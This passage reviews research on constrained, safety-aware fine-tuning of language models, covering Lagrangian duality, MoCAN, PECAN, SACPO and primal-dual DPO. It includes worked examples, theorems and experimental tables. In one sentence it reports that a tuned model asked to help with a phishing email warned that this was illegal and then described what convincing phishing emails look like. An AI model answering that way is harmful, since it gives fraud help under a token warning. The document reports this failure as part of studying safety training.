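Huang and colleagues proved two further properties of $D$. It is smooth, meaning that its curvature has an upper bound. If no cost exceeds $G$ in absolute value, the variance is at most $G^2$, so the curvature is at most $G^2/\beta$. $D$ is also strongly convex near $\lambda^\star$, meaning that its curvature there is at least some positive number $\mu/\beta$, unless the cost depends only on the prompt and so cannot be changed by the choice of response. With several constraints, $\lambda$ has one entry for each, and strong convexity also requires that the constraints not duplicate one another. Strong convexity is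 only local because a very large $\lambda$ concentrates the policy on the lowest-cost responses, which leaves almost no variance.

Projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill and replaces negative values of $\lambda$ with zero, therefore converges quickly. If the curvature bound holds within a distance $\rho$ of $\lambda^\star$, the number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ is of order

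$$\frac{G^2}{\mu}\left(\max\Big\{\ln\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon},0\Big\}+\frac{(\lambda_0-\lambda^\star)^2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value. The second term covers the approach to the neighborhood of $\lambda^\star$. Inside it, each step shrinks the error by a constant factor, so ten times the accuracy costs only a fixed number of extra steps. The published theorem has $G$ where this formula has $G^2$, which appears to be a slip, since the paper's own expression for the curvature contains a variance. The difference matters for scores well above one, like those of the Beaver cost models, because the step size used in the proof would then be too large.

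### An example with three answers

Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, $\beta=1$, and a limit of zero on average cost.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Cost | Best policy, no constraint | Best policy, average cost at most 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Safe answer | 0.40 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Harmful answer | 0.30 | 3 | +1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

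Without a constraint, the weights are $0.3e^0=0.30$, $0.4e^1\approx1.09$ and $0.3e^3\approx6.03$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 7.41, gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.81. The policy's average cost is then about 0.63.

With a price of $\lambda$, the two safe weights grow by a factor $e^\lambda$ and the harmful one shrinks by the same factor. The average cost is zero when the two sides balance:

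$$1.39\,e^{\lambda}=6.03\,e^{-\lambda}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda^\star=\tfrac12\ln 4.34\approx0.73.$$

Gradient descent finds the same value. Starting from zero with a step size of one, it reaches 0.63 after the first step, which adds the average cost, and 0.734 after the second, which is correct to three decimal places.

At the optimum, exactly half of the responses are harmful, because the constraint applies only to the average. Refusals and safe answers have the same cost, so the penalty does not favor refusing, and the ratio between them is the same in the last two columns.

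### Margins over the reference model

The reference model in this example has an average cost of −0.4, which is below the limit. Fine-tuning raises the cost to the limit, increasing the share of harmful answers from 30% to 50%, and the result still satisfies the constraint. A developer who wants fine-tuning to make the model safer needs a different constraint.

Huang and colleagues therefore require the average safety score, $-c$, to improve on the reference model's by at least a margin $b$, which in the notation above means $\tau=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c]-b$. A margin of zero rules out any loss of average safety. In the example, this margin raises $\lambda^\star$ to 1.16 and keeps the harmful share at 30%. A margin of 0.4 raises $\lambda^\star$ to 1.83 and cuts the share to 10%.

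For a known reference model, a required margin of improvement over that model can be converted into an absolute limit on cost, and vice versa, but only the margin can be used without defining a zero on the cost scale. However, a model that improves on a very harmful reference model by the required margin may still be harmful.

Learned scores contain errors, and a further theorem limits the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the difference between the safety scores of two responses to the same prompt, with both responses drawn from the reference model. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the learned scores, its true safety gain falls short of $b$ by at most

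$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt2}\Big(1+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2\big]}\Big).$$

The square root grows as $\hat\pi$ moves away from the reference model. If fine-tuning concentrates the policy on responses that the reference model would give once in a hundred attempts, the shortfall can reach nearly $8\varepsilon$, because a cost model can be accurate on typical responses and wrong on the rare ones that fine-tuning makes common.

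### MoCAN and PECAN

The researchers turned the theory into two algorithms. MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualization) needs reward and cost models. It first samples many responses per prompt from the reference model and scores them. To estimate $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$ for a candidate $\lambda$, it weights each sampled response in proportion to $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ and takes the weighted average of the costs. Gradient descent then finds $\lambda^\star$ without training a language model, and developers can reuse the scored responses for other margins or other values of $\beta$.

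With $\lambda^\star$ in hand, MoCAN fine-tunes the model once, using DPO. DPO relies on the formula for the best policy: for any reward $r$, the optimal policy $\pi_r$ satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so $Z_r(x)$ cancels, and the language model itself can replace the reward model in the comparison loss. MoCAN uses the combined score $r-\lambda^\star c$ to generate artificial preferences between pairs of responses. Running DPO on these preferences would yield $\pi_{\lambda^\star}$ if the data were unlimited and the network could represent every policy.

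PECAN (preference-based constrained alignment via dualization) is for developers who have comparisons but no score models. It uses DPO to train one model, $\pi_r$, on the helpfulness comparisons and another, $\pi_g$, on the safety comparisons. By the formula above, $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta\log(\pi_g/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can replace the helpfulness and safety scores. The unknown terms $\beta\log Z(x)$ depend only on the prompt, so they cancel when the constraint compares the policy with the reference model, though not when it sets an absolute limit. PECAN finds $\lambda^\star$ from these substitute scores and trains a third model on their combination.

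### Predicted and measured safety

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same starting model as Dai and colleagues (a reproduction of Alpaca-7B), the first-round Beaver reward and cost models, and about 30,000 comparisons. They estimated $D$ from 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, chose eight values of $\lambda$, and predicted how much each would change the average safety score. They then fine-tuned a model with MoCAN for each value and measured the change on test prompts.

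| $\lambda$ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the measured interval. In the other two, at $\lambda=0.50$ and $0.90$, the model was safer than predicted. This is good accuracy for a calculation made before training. But at the three largest values of $\lambda$, the interval's midpoint is 0.1 to 0.2 points below the prediction, so the results do not establish that those models met their margins.

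The same cost model guided the training and measured the result, so the table can show whether training achieved the predicted score but not whether people would find the responses less harmful. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses separately, MoCAN had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety of the methods tested, including the original Beaver-v1, and PECAN did slightly worse. The researchers attribute part of the difference to PECAN's substitute scores, whose implied probabilities matched human preferences less well than the Beaver models' did. The published samples also include a familiar failure. When prompted for help with a phishing email, the MoCAN model with $\lambda=2$ warned that this was illegal, then described what convincing phishing emails usually look like.

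The estimate of $\lambda^\star$ stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large margins. The formula suggests that this is because the estimate depends almost entirely on the best few responses in each sample. The experiments used $\beta=0.1$, so a one-point lead in the combined score multiplies a response's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and reweighting can't favor a safe, helpful response that the reference model didn't produce. The predictions in the table are therefore for a policy that roughly picks the best of 128 responses, which may differ from the exact optimum.

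Training took about 15 hours per model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. The researchers compare this with 20 hours on a faster card for an earlier primal-dual method. Safe RLHF's developers did not publish a training time, so the researchers guess that it would take 40 to 60 hours.

### Constrained DPO and SACPO

Two other groups derived the same optimal policy in 2024. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, prove strong duality using the fact that the objective is concave in the policy. Their method, Constrained DPO, uses the same expression for the slope of $D$ but evaluates it by fine-tuning a model with DPO at each $\lambda$. Huang and colleagues object to the amount of computation this takes and point out that the update can make $\lambda$ negative, which would reward the model for harm whenever its average harm was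 below the limit.

The test of Constrained DPO used Llama-2-7B and 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, with a cost limit of zero. Ordinary DPO gave an average reward of 6.16 and an average cost of 12.45. With $\lambda=0.4$, Constrained DPO reached a reward of 4.26 and a cost of −0.58, just inside the limit. Beaver-v1 was much safer, with a cost of −11.64, but its reward was only 0.39. Beaver-v1 started from an older model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

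Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, split the exponential in the formula into two factors:

$$\pi_{\lambda}\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}_{\text{helpfulness}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{e^{-\lambda c/\beta}}_{\text{safety}}.$$

The first factor gives the best policy for helpfulness alone. Wachi and colleagues' method, SACPO, trains this policy first, then uses it as the reference model for a second round of training on safety, with $\beta/\lambda$ as the weight of the KL penalty. In the three-answer example, the first round produces the unconstrained column and the second turns it into the constrained one. Training on safety first would give the same result in theory, though it might not for a real network. Wachi and colleagues prove upper bounds on the loss of reward and on the constraint violation,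 and report that SACPO improved Alpaca-7B more than Safe RLHF did on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Huang and colleagues object that SACPO sets $\lambda$ conservatively, so it may not solve the original problem.

### From all distributions to a real network

These derivations all assume the policy can be any distribution, but a network with weights $\theta$ can represent only some distributions, and its training problem is not convex. The $\lambda$ that is optimal over all distributions may therefore be wrong for the network, and the best network for a given $\lambda$ may fail to meet the limit.

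Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, bound both errors in terms of a parametrization gap, $\nu$. This is a number such that for every policy $\pi$ there is some $\theta$ for which, on every prompt, the following two quantities are at most $\nu$:

- the sum over responses of $|\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)|$
- the difference between the KL divergences of $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi$ from the reference model

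Suppose no reward and no constraint value $c-\tau$ exceeds $M$ in size. Replace $\pi_\lambda$ by the closest network. The average reward then changes by at most $M\nu$, the penalty for cost by at most $\lambda M\nu$, and the KL penalty by at most $\beta\nu$. If $D_\theta$ is the dual function when only networks are allowed, it follows that

$$0\le D(\lambda)-D_\theta(\lambda)\le(M+\beta+M\lambda)\,\nu.$$

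The theorem on the duality gap has the same form. Let $P_\theta^\star$ be the best value that a feasible network can achieve, and $D_\theta^\star$ the minimum of $D_\theta$. If some network meets the constraint with a margin greater than $M\nu$, then

$$0\le D_\theta^\star-P_\theta^\star\le(M+\beta+M\lambda_\nu)\,\nu,$$

where $\lambda_\nu$ is the optimal price, over all distributions, when the limit is stricter by $M\nu$. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, prove the same bound for models that translate questions into database queries. Their constraints are yes-or-no properties, such as whether a query runs, which must hold at least 95% of the time. The scores are then at most one in size, which makes the bound far tighter than it is for Beaver scores.

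A small duality gap does not by itself mean that the trained model is safe. For the network that maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^\star$, which is what MoCAN aims for, Zhang and colleagues show that the average cost differs from that of the ideal policy by at most

$$\sqrt{2L\,(M+\beta+M\lambda^\star)\,\nu},$$

where $L$ is the largest curvature of $D$. The square root follows from the identity used to derive $\pi_\lambda$: a policy whose Lagrangian value is $\delta$ below the maximum has a KL divergence of $\delta/\beta$ from $\pi_\lambda$, and its average cost can differ by an amount proportional to the square root of that divergence. As a result, the bound on cost is much weaker than the bound on the duality gap. Take $M=20$, $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ and a standard deviation in cost of five points, so that $L=250$. Guaranteeing a duality gap below one point requires $\nu$ to be below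 0.025, but guaranteeing an error in cost below one point requires it to be below 0.00005.

Nobody seems to have measured $\nu$. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should be small because large transformers can approximate any function and because fine-tuned models stay close to the reference model. The first reason applies to networks of unlimited size, and a counting argument shows that $\nu$ cannot be small for a fixed network if the definition covers all possible prompts. The argument uses only policies that give each prompt a fixed answer, either "yes" or "no". If two of these policies disagree on some prompt, no network can be at a distance below one from both, so $\nu$ can be below one only if each policy has its own setting of the weights. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ settings, while $N$ prompts allow $2^N$ such policies, and a vocabulary of 32,000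 tokens gives over 30 trillion prompts of just three tokens. There are therefore more policies than settings, so $\nu$ is at least one, and the theorem doesn't apply because no policy can meet the constraint by more than $M$.

With a few thousand training prompts, the same count does not rule out a small $\nu$. The proofs also use only a few policies, so an assumption about those policies alone might be enough. That would make the second argument, about staying close to the reference model, more relevant.

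The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network for the given $\lambda$, which nobody can verify for a non-convex problem. Estimating the shortfall $\delta$ of a particular trained model would be more practical, since $\delta$ includes both the limits of the network and any failure of training. It equals $D(\lambda)$ minus the model's Lagrangian value, and both terms can be estimated from samples, though $D(\lambda)$ is hard to estimate when $\beta$ is small. The closest existing evidence is the comparison of predicted and measured safety.

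Huang and colleagues found that measured gains closely matched predicted gains of up to 5.39. Zhang and colleagues repeated the one-shot method with the same starting model, comparisons and score models, at margins from 3 to 9. Their trained models tended to fall short of the smaller margins and overshoot the larger ones, so the two sets of results partly conflict where they overlap.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues return to updating $\lambda$ between rounds of training. They start from the one-shot value, fine-tune for one epoch (a single pass through the data), measure the model's safety on 600 prompts with 64 responses each, adjust $\lambda$, and repeat. The total number of epochs matches the one-shot method. The resulting models came closer to the required margins and were more helpful at the same level of safety. In a second test, with separate constraints on harmlessness and humor,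 they generally came close to both margins for 14 pairs of margins. The gain in helpfulness fell from 1.11 points under one of the mildest pairs to −0.02 under one of the strictest.

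## Primal-dual DPO: error bounds from a fixed set of preferences

Every method so far relies on scores fitted to a limited number of human comparisons. Huang and colleagues bounded the damage a given error in those scores can do, but developers also need to know how large the error will be after, say, 27,000 comparisons. Du, Kong and Srikant's *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* bounds the combined error for a constrained version of direct preference optimization (DPO).

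### Direct preference optimization

DPO replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning of ordinary RLHF with a single round of training on the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, used the fact from the previous section that $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can stand in for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO therefore minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

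where $y_w$ is the preferred response. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and training has made the preferred response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy and the other response a tenth as likely. The implied lead in reward is $0.1\times\ln 100\approx0.46$, which corresponds to a 61% chance that a person prefers $y_w$. If people in fact prefer it 75% of the time, the loss is smallest when the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, instead of 100.

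DPO needs only two language models in memory, the one being trained and the reference policy, and generates no text during training. However, its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Training on them also changes the probabilities of other responses, and the loss does not measure whether those changes are good.

### Training on harm comparisons

To find the best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ with ordinary DPO, developers would need comparisons based on $r-\lambda c$, which annotators do not provide. MoCAN uses score models to generate artificial comparisons. Du and colleagues instead rearrange the formula for the best policy to isolate the cost.

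Let $\pi_r$ be the model that DPO produces from the helpfulness comparisons, $\pi_\lambda$ the best policy at price $\lambda$, and $y_w$ now the more harmful response of a pair. Then

$$c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

The more harmful a response is, the further $\pi_\lambda$ lowers its probability relative to the helpfulness model $\pi_r$. Substituting this relation into the Bradley-Terry loss, and replacing $\pi_\lambda$ with the model being trained, gives a loss that requires only harm comparisons and $\pi_r$. Developers therefore train two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs (a reward model, a cost model and a policy).

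This loss is the same as DPO on the harm comparisons, with the safer response preferred, $\pi_r$ as the reference policy and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. That is also the second stage of SACPO, the method of Wachi and colleagues. For a fixed $\lambda$, the two methods therefore minimize the same loss. The new method, PD-DPO (primal-dual DPO), adds a rule for finding $\lambda$. Each round has three steps:

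1. Train a policy $\pi_k$ with the loss above at the current price $\lambda_k$.
2. Sample $N$ responses from $\pi_k$ and collect $M$ yes-or-no judgments of whether each is unsafe. The theory assumes that an annotator answers "unsafe" with probability $\sigma(c)$, so the share of such answers gives an estimate of $c$. Average the $N$ estimates.
3. Raise or lower $\lambda$ according to this average, keeping it between $0$ and $2\rho$, where $\rho$ is a known upper bound on the optimal multiplier.

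After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns one of the $K$ policies at random.

### The bound, term by term

Let $C$ and $R$ be the largest possible sizes of a cost and a reward, and $S$ the number of possible prompt-response pairs. Du and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost of the returned policy exceeds zero by at most a constant times the sum of these terms:

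| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| $\frac{C}{\rho\sqrt K}\Big(\frac{(\lambda_1-2\rho)^2}{\lambda_1}+\lambda_1\Big)$ | $\lambda$ starts at the wrong value | More training rounds |
| $C\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)/N}$ | Each round samples only some responses | More responses per round |
| $W\sqrt{\log(SNK/\delta)/M}$ | Annotators' safety judgments vary | More judgments per response |
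| $a(C)\,\kappa_c$ | The dataset has limited harm comparisons | More harm comparisons, better spread |
| $a(R)\,\kappa_r/\rho$ | The dataset has limited helpfulness comparisons | More helpfulness comparisons, better spread |

Suboptimality is how far the policy's objective value falls below that of the best feasible policy. The bound on it is $\lambda_1C/\sqrt K$ plus $\rho$ times the last four terms. The first three terms in the table shrink slowly. Halving the first takes four times as many rounds, and each round trains a language model. Because the algorithm picks its policy at random, the guarantee is an average over rounds and does not cover the last model specifically.

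The multipliers $W$ and $a$ grow exponentially with the size of the scores:

$$a(z)=\sqrt{(e^{z}+e^{-z}+2)^2\,(S+\log\tfrac1\delta)+\gamma z^2},$$

where $\gamma>0$ is a free parameter. When one response is much more harmful than another, nearly everyone makes the same choice, so the comparisons reveal little about the size of the difference. The same problem affects the safety judgments. If $C=5$, only about one annotator in 150 calls the safest possible response unsafe. If all the annotators in a sample call it safe, its estimated cost is minus infinity. The factor $W$ is finite and positive only if $M$ exceeds roughly $(1+e^C)^2\approx22{,}000$ times the logarithm in the third row. That means hundreds of thousands of judgments for every sampled response.

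### Why thin coverage weakens the bound

The quantities $\kappa_c$ and $\kappa_r$ measure coverage. To define them, give each of the $S$ prompt-response pairs its own coordinate, and let $\phi(x,y)$ be the vector with a 1 in that pair's coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The harm comparisons enter through the matrix

$$\Sigma_c=\sum_{(x,y,y')}\big(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big)\big(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big)^{\top}.$$

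The uncertainty about a response is $\sqrt{\phi^\top(\Sigma_c+\gamma I)^{-1}\phi}$. Then $\kappa_c$ is the average uncertainty over the responses of the best policy, plus its average over the responses of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. The definition of $\kappa_r$ is the same but uses helpfulness comparisons.

A response that appears in no comparison has the maximum uncertainty, $1/\sqrt\gamma$. If the policies produce only such responses, the fourth term in the table is at least $2C$. But no policy can have an expected cost above $C$, so the bound gives no information in this case.

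This is the normal case for language models, because nearly everything a trained model writes is absent from its training comparisons. A dataset of 27,000 comparisons contains at most 54,000 responses, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ ten-token responses. A neural network can still generalize from the responses in the dataset to similar new ones, but the theorem treats every response as unrelated to every other.

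The published formula has a further flaw, which remains even when coverage is perfect. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, and annotators compare them $n$ times. The uncertainty about each is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac1\gamma+\tfrac1{2n+\gamma}\Big)},$$

which never falls below $1/\sqrt{2\gamma}$. The fourth term therefore stays above $1.4C$ for every $n$ and $\gamma$. This happens because comparisons cannot detect a shift in all the scores for a prompt. Du and colleagues claim that the errors can come arbitrarily close to zero with enough well-spread data. The claim is probably right, since the trained policies depend only on differences in score, but the proof would need to measure uncertainty about differences. In this example, that uncertainty does shrink, in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

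### Collecting new comparisons

When developers can collect more comparisons during training, they can use them to fill gaps in the data. A second algorithm by Du and colleagues does this with an exploration bonus. Its DPO loss for helpfulness subtracts a term from the preferred response's implied score, and the term is larger when the data contain little information about that response. Training compensates by raising the response's probability, so the model produces poorly covered responses more often and annotators compare them. The harm loss has a similar bonus.

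The coverage terms then disappear from the bound, so it no longer depends on how well the original data covered the possible responses. The error instead shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{S/K}$, apart from logarithms and the exponential factors. But $S$ counts all possible prompt-response pairs, so the number of rounds, $K$, would have to be comparable to $10^{45}$ even for one prompt with ten-token responses. The theorem shows that exploration can fix poor coverage in principle, though not at this scale. The experiments did not include the exploration algorithm.

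### Sharing information between responses

Latham and Moharrami, in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, avoid the dependence on $S$ by assuming that scores are linear in $d$ known features of a prompt and response, such as the output of a fixed text encoder. A comparison then carries information about every response with related features. The errors depend on $d$, the number of comparisons $n$, and a coverage number $s$, which is smallest when the compared pairs hardly differ in some direction of the feature space. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in any score is at most of order

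$$e^{2B}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n\,s}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible score. For features of length at most one, $s$ is at most $2/d$, so the error grows at least in proportion to $d$.

In this setting, a target population and a protected group give preferences over the same pairs of responses. The developer maximizes the population's expected score, minus the KL penalty, while keeping the group's expected score above a floor $J_{\min}$. For example, a company could make a model as useful as possible to most customers without letting its average value to a minority fall below a set level.

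Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the largest error in the population's estimated scores and $\varepsilon_2$ the largest error in the group's. For any policy, replacing the true scores with the estimates changes the Lagrangian by at most $\varepsilon_1+\lambda\varepsilon_2$. The dual function is the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies, so it changes by at most the same amount.

The slope of the dual function, which determines whether $\lambda$ should rise or fall, can be further off. Errors in the scores also change which policy is best at a given $\lambda$, and this effect is proportional to $1/\beta$. The price the algorithm finds may therefore be quite wrong. But the group's estimated average score under the final policy is still within $\varepsilon_2$ of the true average. Latham and Moharrami use this to show that after $T$ updates of $\lambda$ the group's true average falls short of the floor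 by at most

$$\varepsilon_2+\frac{L\Lambda}{T+1},$$

where $L$ bounds the curvature of the estimated dual function and $\Lambda$ is the highest price allowed. The objective falls short of its best feasible value by at most $\min\{2\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_1^2/(2\beta)\}+\Lambda\varepsilon_2$. Once errors are small, halving $\varepsilon_1$ cuts its contribution to a quarter, while halving $\varepsilon_2$ only halves its contribution.

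A second version of the algorithm removes the shortfall by raising the floor to $J_{\min}+\varepsilon_2$. It repeatedly halves an interval of candidate Lagrange multipliers, always keeping an upper end whose policy meets the higher floor according to the estimated scores. The true average is then at least $J_{\min}$ with probability $1-\delta$, which is the sense in which the constraint is "certified". If no policy clears the higher floor, the algorithm stops without returning one. The guarantee covers only the group's average welfare over a known distribution of prompts, so the model may still treat individual members badly, or treat the whole group badly on some prompts.

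The certificate also assumes linear scores and requires computing the best policy exactly, which is possible for a short list of candidate responses but not for free text. The test used two candidates per prompt, with 768 features and about 74,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, and did not train a language model. Its objective was safety, with a floor on helpfulness and no protected group. The policy's average helpfulness score was −0.6479 on the training data, just below the floor of −0.6473, and −0.6287 on the test data.

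Latham and Moharrami did not run the certified version here, and it would probably have returned nothing. Judging by the published figures, the most helpful policy exceeds the floor by only about 0.10, so $\varepsilon_2$ would have to be smaller than that. The fitted parameters had a norm of about 116, and with $B=116$ the factor $e^{2B}$ is about $10^{100}$.

### Experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model

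Du and colleagues tested PD-DPO on the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B that Huang and colleagues had used, with about 27,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. One version fixed $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other started from the model trained with $\lambda=2$ and updated $\lambda$ during 20 more training steps, which took less than an hour. The baselines were Beaver-v3, DPO on harm comparisons alone, PECAN, SACPO and its variant P-SACPO, and SafeDPO, which reorders the comparisons by safety and trains only one model.

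The first-round Beaver reward and cost models scored the responses. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, both versions of PD-DPO beat all the baselines. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the versions with $\lambda$ fixed at 2, 3 or 4 did about as well as P-SACPO and worse than Beaver-v3. GPT-4 ranked the methods similarly when it judged the version with $\lambda=3$. Training Beaver-v3 required eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards, while the fixed-$\lambda$ versions needed one 96-gigabyte card.

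PD-DPO also beat SACPO, but this is weak evidence that PD-DPO is the better method. The SACPO model used $\beta/\lambda=0.025$, the same value as PD-DPO with $\lambda=4$, so those two models were trained with the same loss. Any difference between them must come from other choices, such as the learning rate, which was $3\times10^{-5}$ for PD-DPO and $2\times10^{-5}$ for SACPO.

Two further tests varied the amount of helpfulness data and the limit on cost:

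| Version | Setting | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=3$ | All helpfulness comparisons | −10.60 | 0.14 |
| $\lambda=3$ | 10% of them | −11.51 | −0.02 |
| $\lambda=3$ | 1% of them | −12.12 | −0.69 |
| Updated $\lambda$ | Limit of 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| Updated $\lambda$ | Limit of 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| Updated $\lambda$ | Limit of 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| Updated $\lambda$ | Limit of 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

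Removing 99% of the helpfulness comparisons left about 270 and lowered the average reward by only 0.83 points. The network may be generalizing well from those that remain, which the theorem's table cannot do because it treats responses as unrelated. Alternatively, the helpfulness stage may contribute little.

The results for the updated $\lambda$ are puzzling, and the paper does not explain them. Du and colleagues chose a limit of 1.495 and report that updating $\lambda$ significantly improved on the fixed value of 2. Yet at that limit the model was far more harmful and far less helpful than the model with $\lambda=3$. Raising the limit by 0.005 raised the reward by 5.7 points. Three of the four models had an average cost above their own limit. Training used a different Beaver cost model, which might explain some of the excess cost but hardly the poor reward.

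None of these runs matches the algorithm in the theorem. The theorem assumes exact minimization over policies with bounded scores, but the experiments dropped the bounds and used ordinary gradient descent. They either fixed $\lambda$ or updated it with a learned cost model, and never set it from human safety judgments. The theorem also covers only policies represented as tables of probabilities, not networks. Du and colleagues leave policies with shared parameters to future work, so the parametrization gap discussed earlier applies here too.

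### When DPO and RLHF agree

These proofs rely on DPO having the same solution as RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only under a condition. Write $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ for how strongly a policy favors the response that people prefer. For the best RLHF policy,

$$\delta_{\pi^\star}=\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

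Their condition is that $\delta_{\pi^\star}$ be positive for every pair in the data. It fails when the reference policy strongly favors the less preferred response, $y_l$. If the reference policy is 100 times as likely to give $y_l$ as $y_w$, $\beta=0.1$, and the reward of $y_w$ is 0.3 higher, then $\delta_{\pi^\star}=-4.6+3=-1.6$. The best RLHF policy is then still about five times as likely to give $y_l$ as $y_w$. The DPO loss on this pair, by contrast, keeps falling as $y_w$ becomes more likely.

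Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and $\beta=0.1$. Some of these failures are probably due to length, since a long response tends to have a lower probability than a short one. Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference policy worse by training it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO then had a length-adjusted win rate of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, while their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, had a rate of 24% to 28%.

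Their claim that equivalence holds only under this condition is too strong. Their own appendix acknowledges that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^\star}$. The two methods separate in their argument because each pair has one fixed winner, which makes the DPO loss fall forever. But this also happens when the condition holds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose $y_w$ with some probability $p$ below one, so a large dataset contains both choices. The average DPO loss on the pair is then

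$$-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u),\qquad u=\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(u)=p$. That gives exactly $\delta_\pi=\delta_{\pi^\star}$, whether positive or negative. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) likewise concludes that DPO and RLHF give the same policy when their KL weights match, even if annotators have different preferences, although neither then maximizes the annotators' average utility.

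The PD-DPO theorem still holds despite the objection because its proof does not use the condition. The proof shows that the rearranged loss and the Safe RLHF procedure have the same set of optimal policies when all scores are bounded. The bounds also keep scores finite when every comparison of a pair has the same winner. The experiments dropped these bounds, so the equivalence proof does not cover their models.

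Even where the equivalence holds, the best constrained policy can favor harmful responses to a few prompts where the reference policy strongly favors them, because the constraint limits only the average harm across prompts.

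## Optimistic primal-dual updates: convergence of the final model

PD-DPO's guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from all training rounds, but developers usually deploy the policy from the last round. Li, Ju and Shroff claim a guarantee for that last policy in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. Their method uses optimistic updates, which correct each gradient using the previous one.

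### Why an average says little about the last iterate

A bound on the average violation follows almost directly from the rule for updating $\lambda$. Let $g_k=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[c]-\tau$ be the violation at step $k$. Each update adds at least $\eta g_k$ to $\lambda$ (more if the rule has to raise a negative result to zero). Adding up $K$ updates gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

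If $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 5 over 1,000 steps with $\eta=0.1$, the average violation is at most 0.05. But large violations at some steps can be offset by large slack at others, so this bound on the average does not limit the last policy's violation.

The bound on the average applies to a mixture policy, which stores every iterate and picks one at random for each prompt. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraints badly. A thousand copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would fill about 14 terabytes. Averaging the copies' weights would save space but produce a different model, which the bound does not cover.

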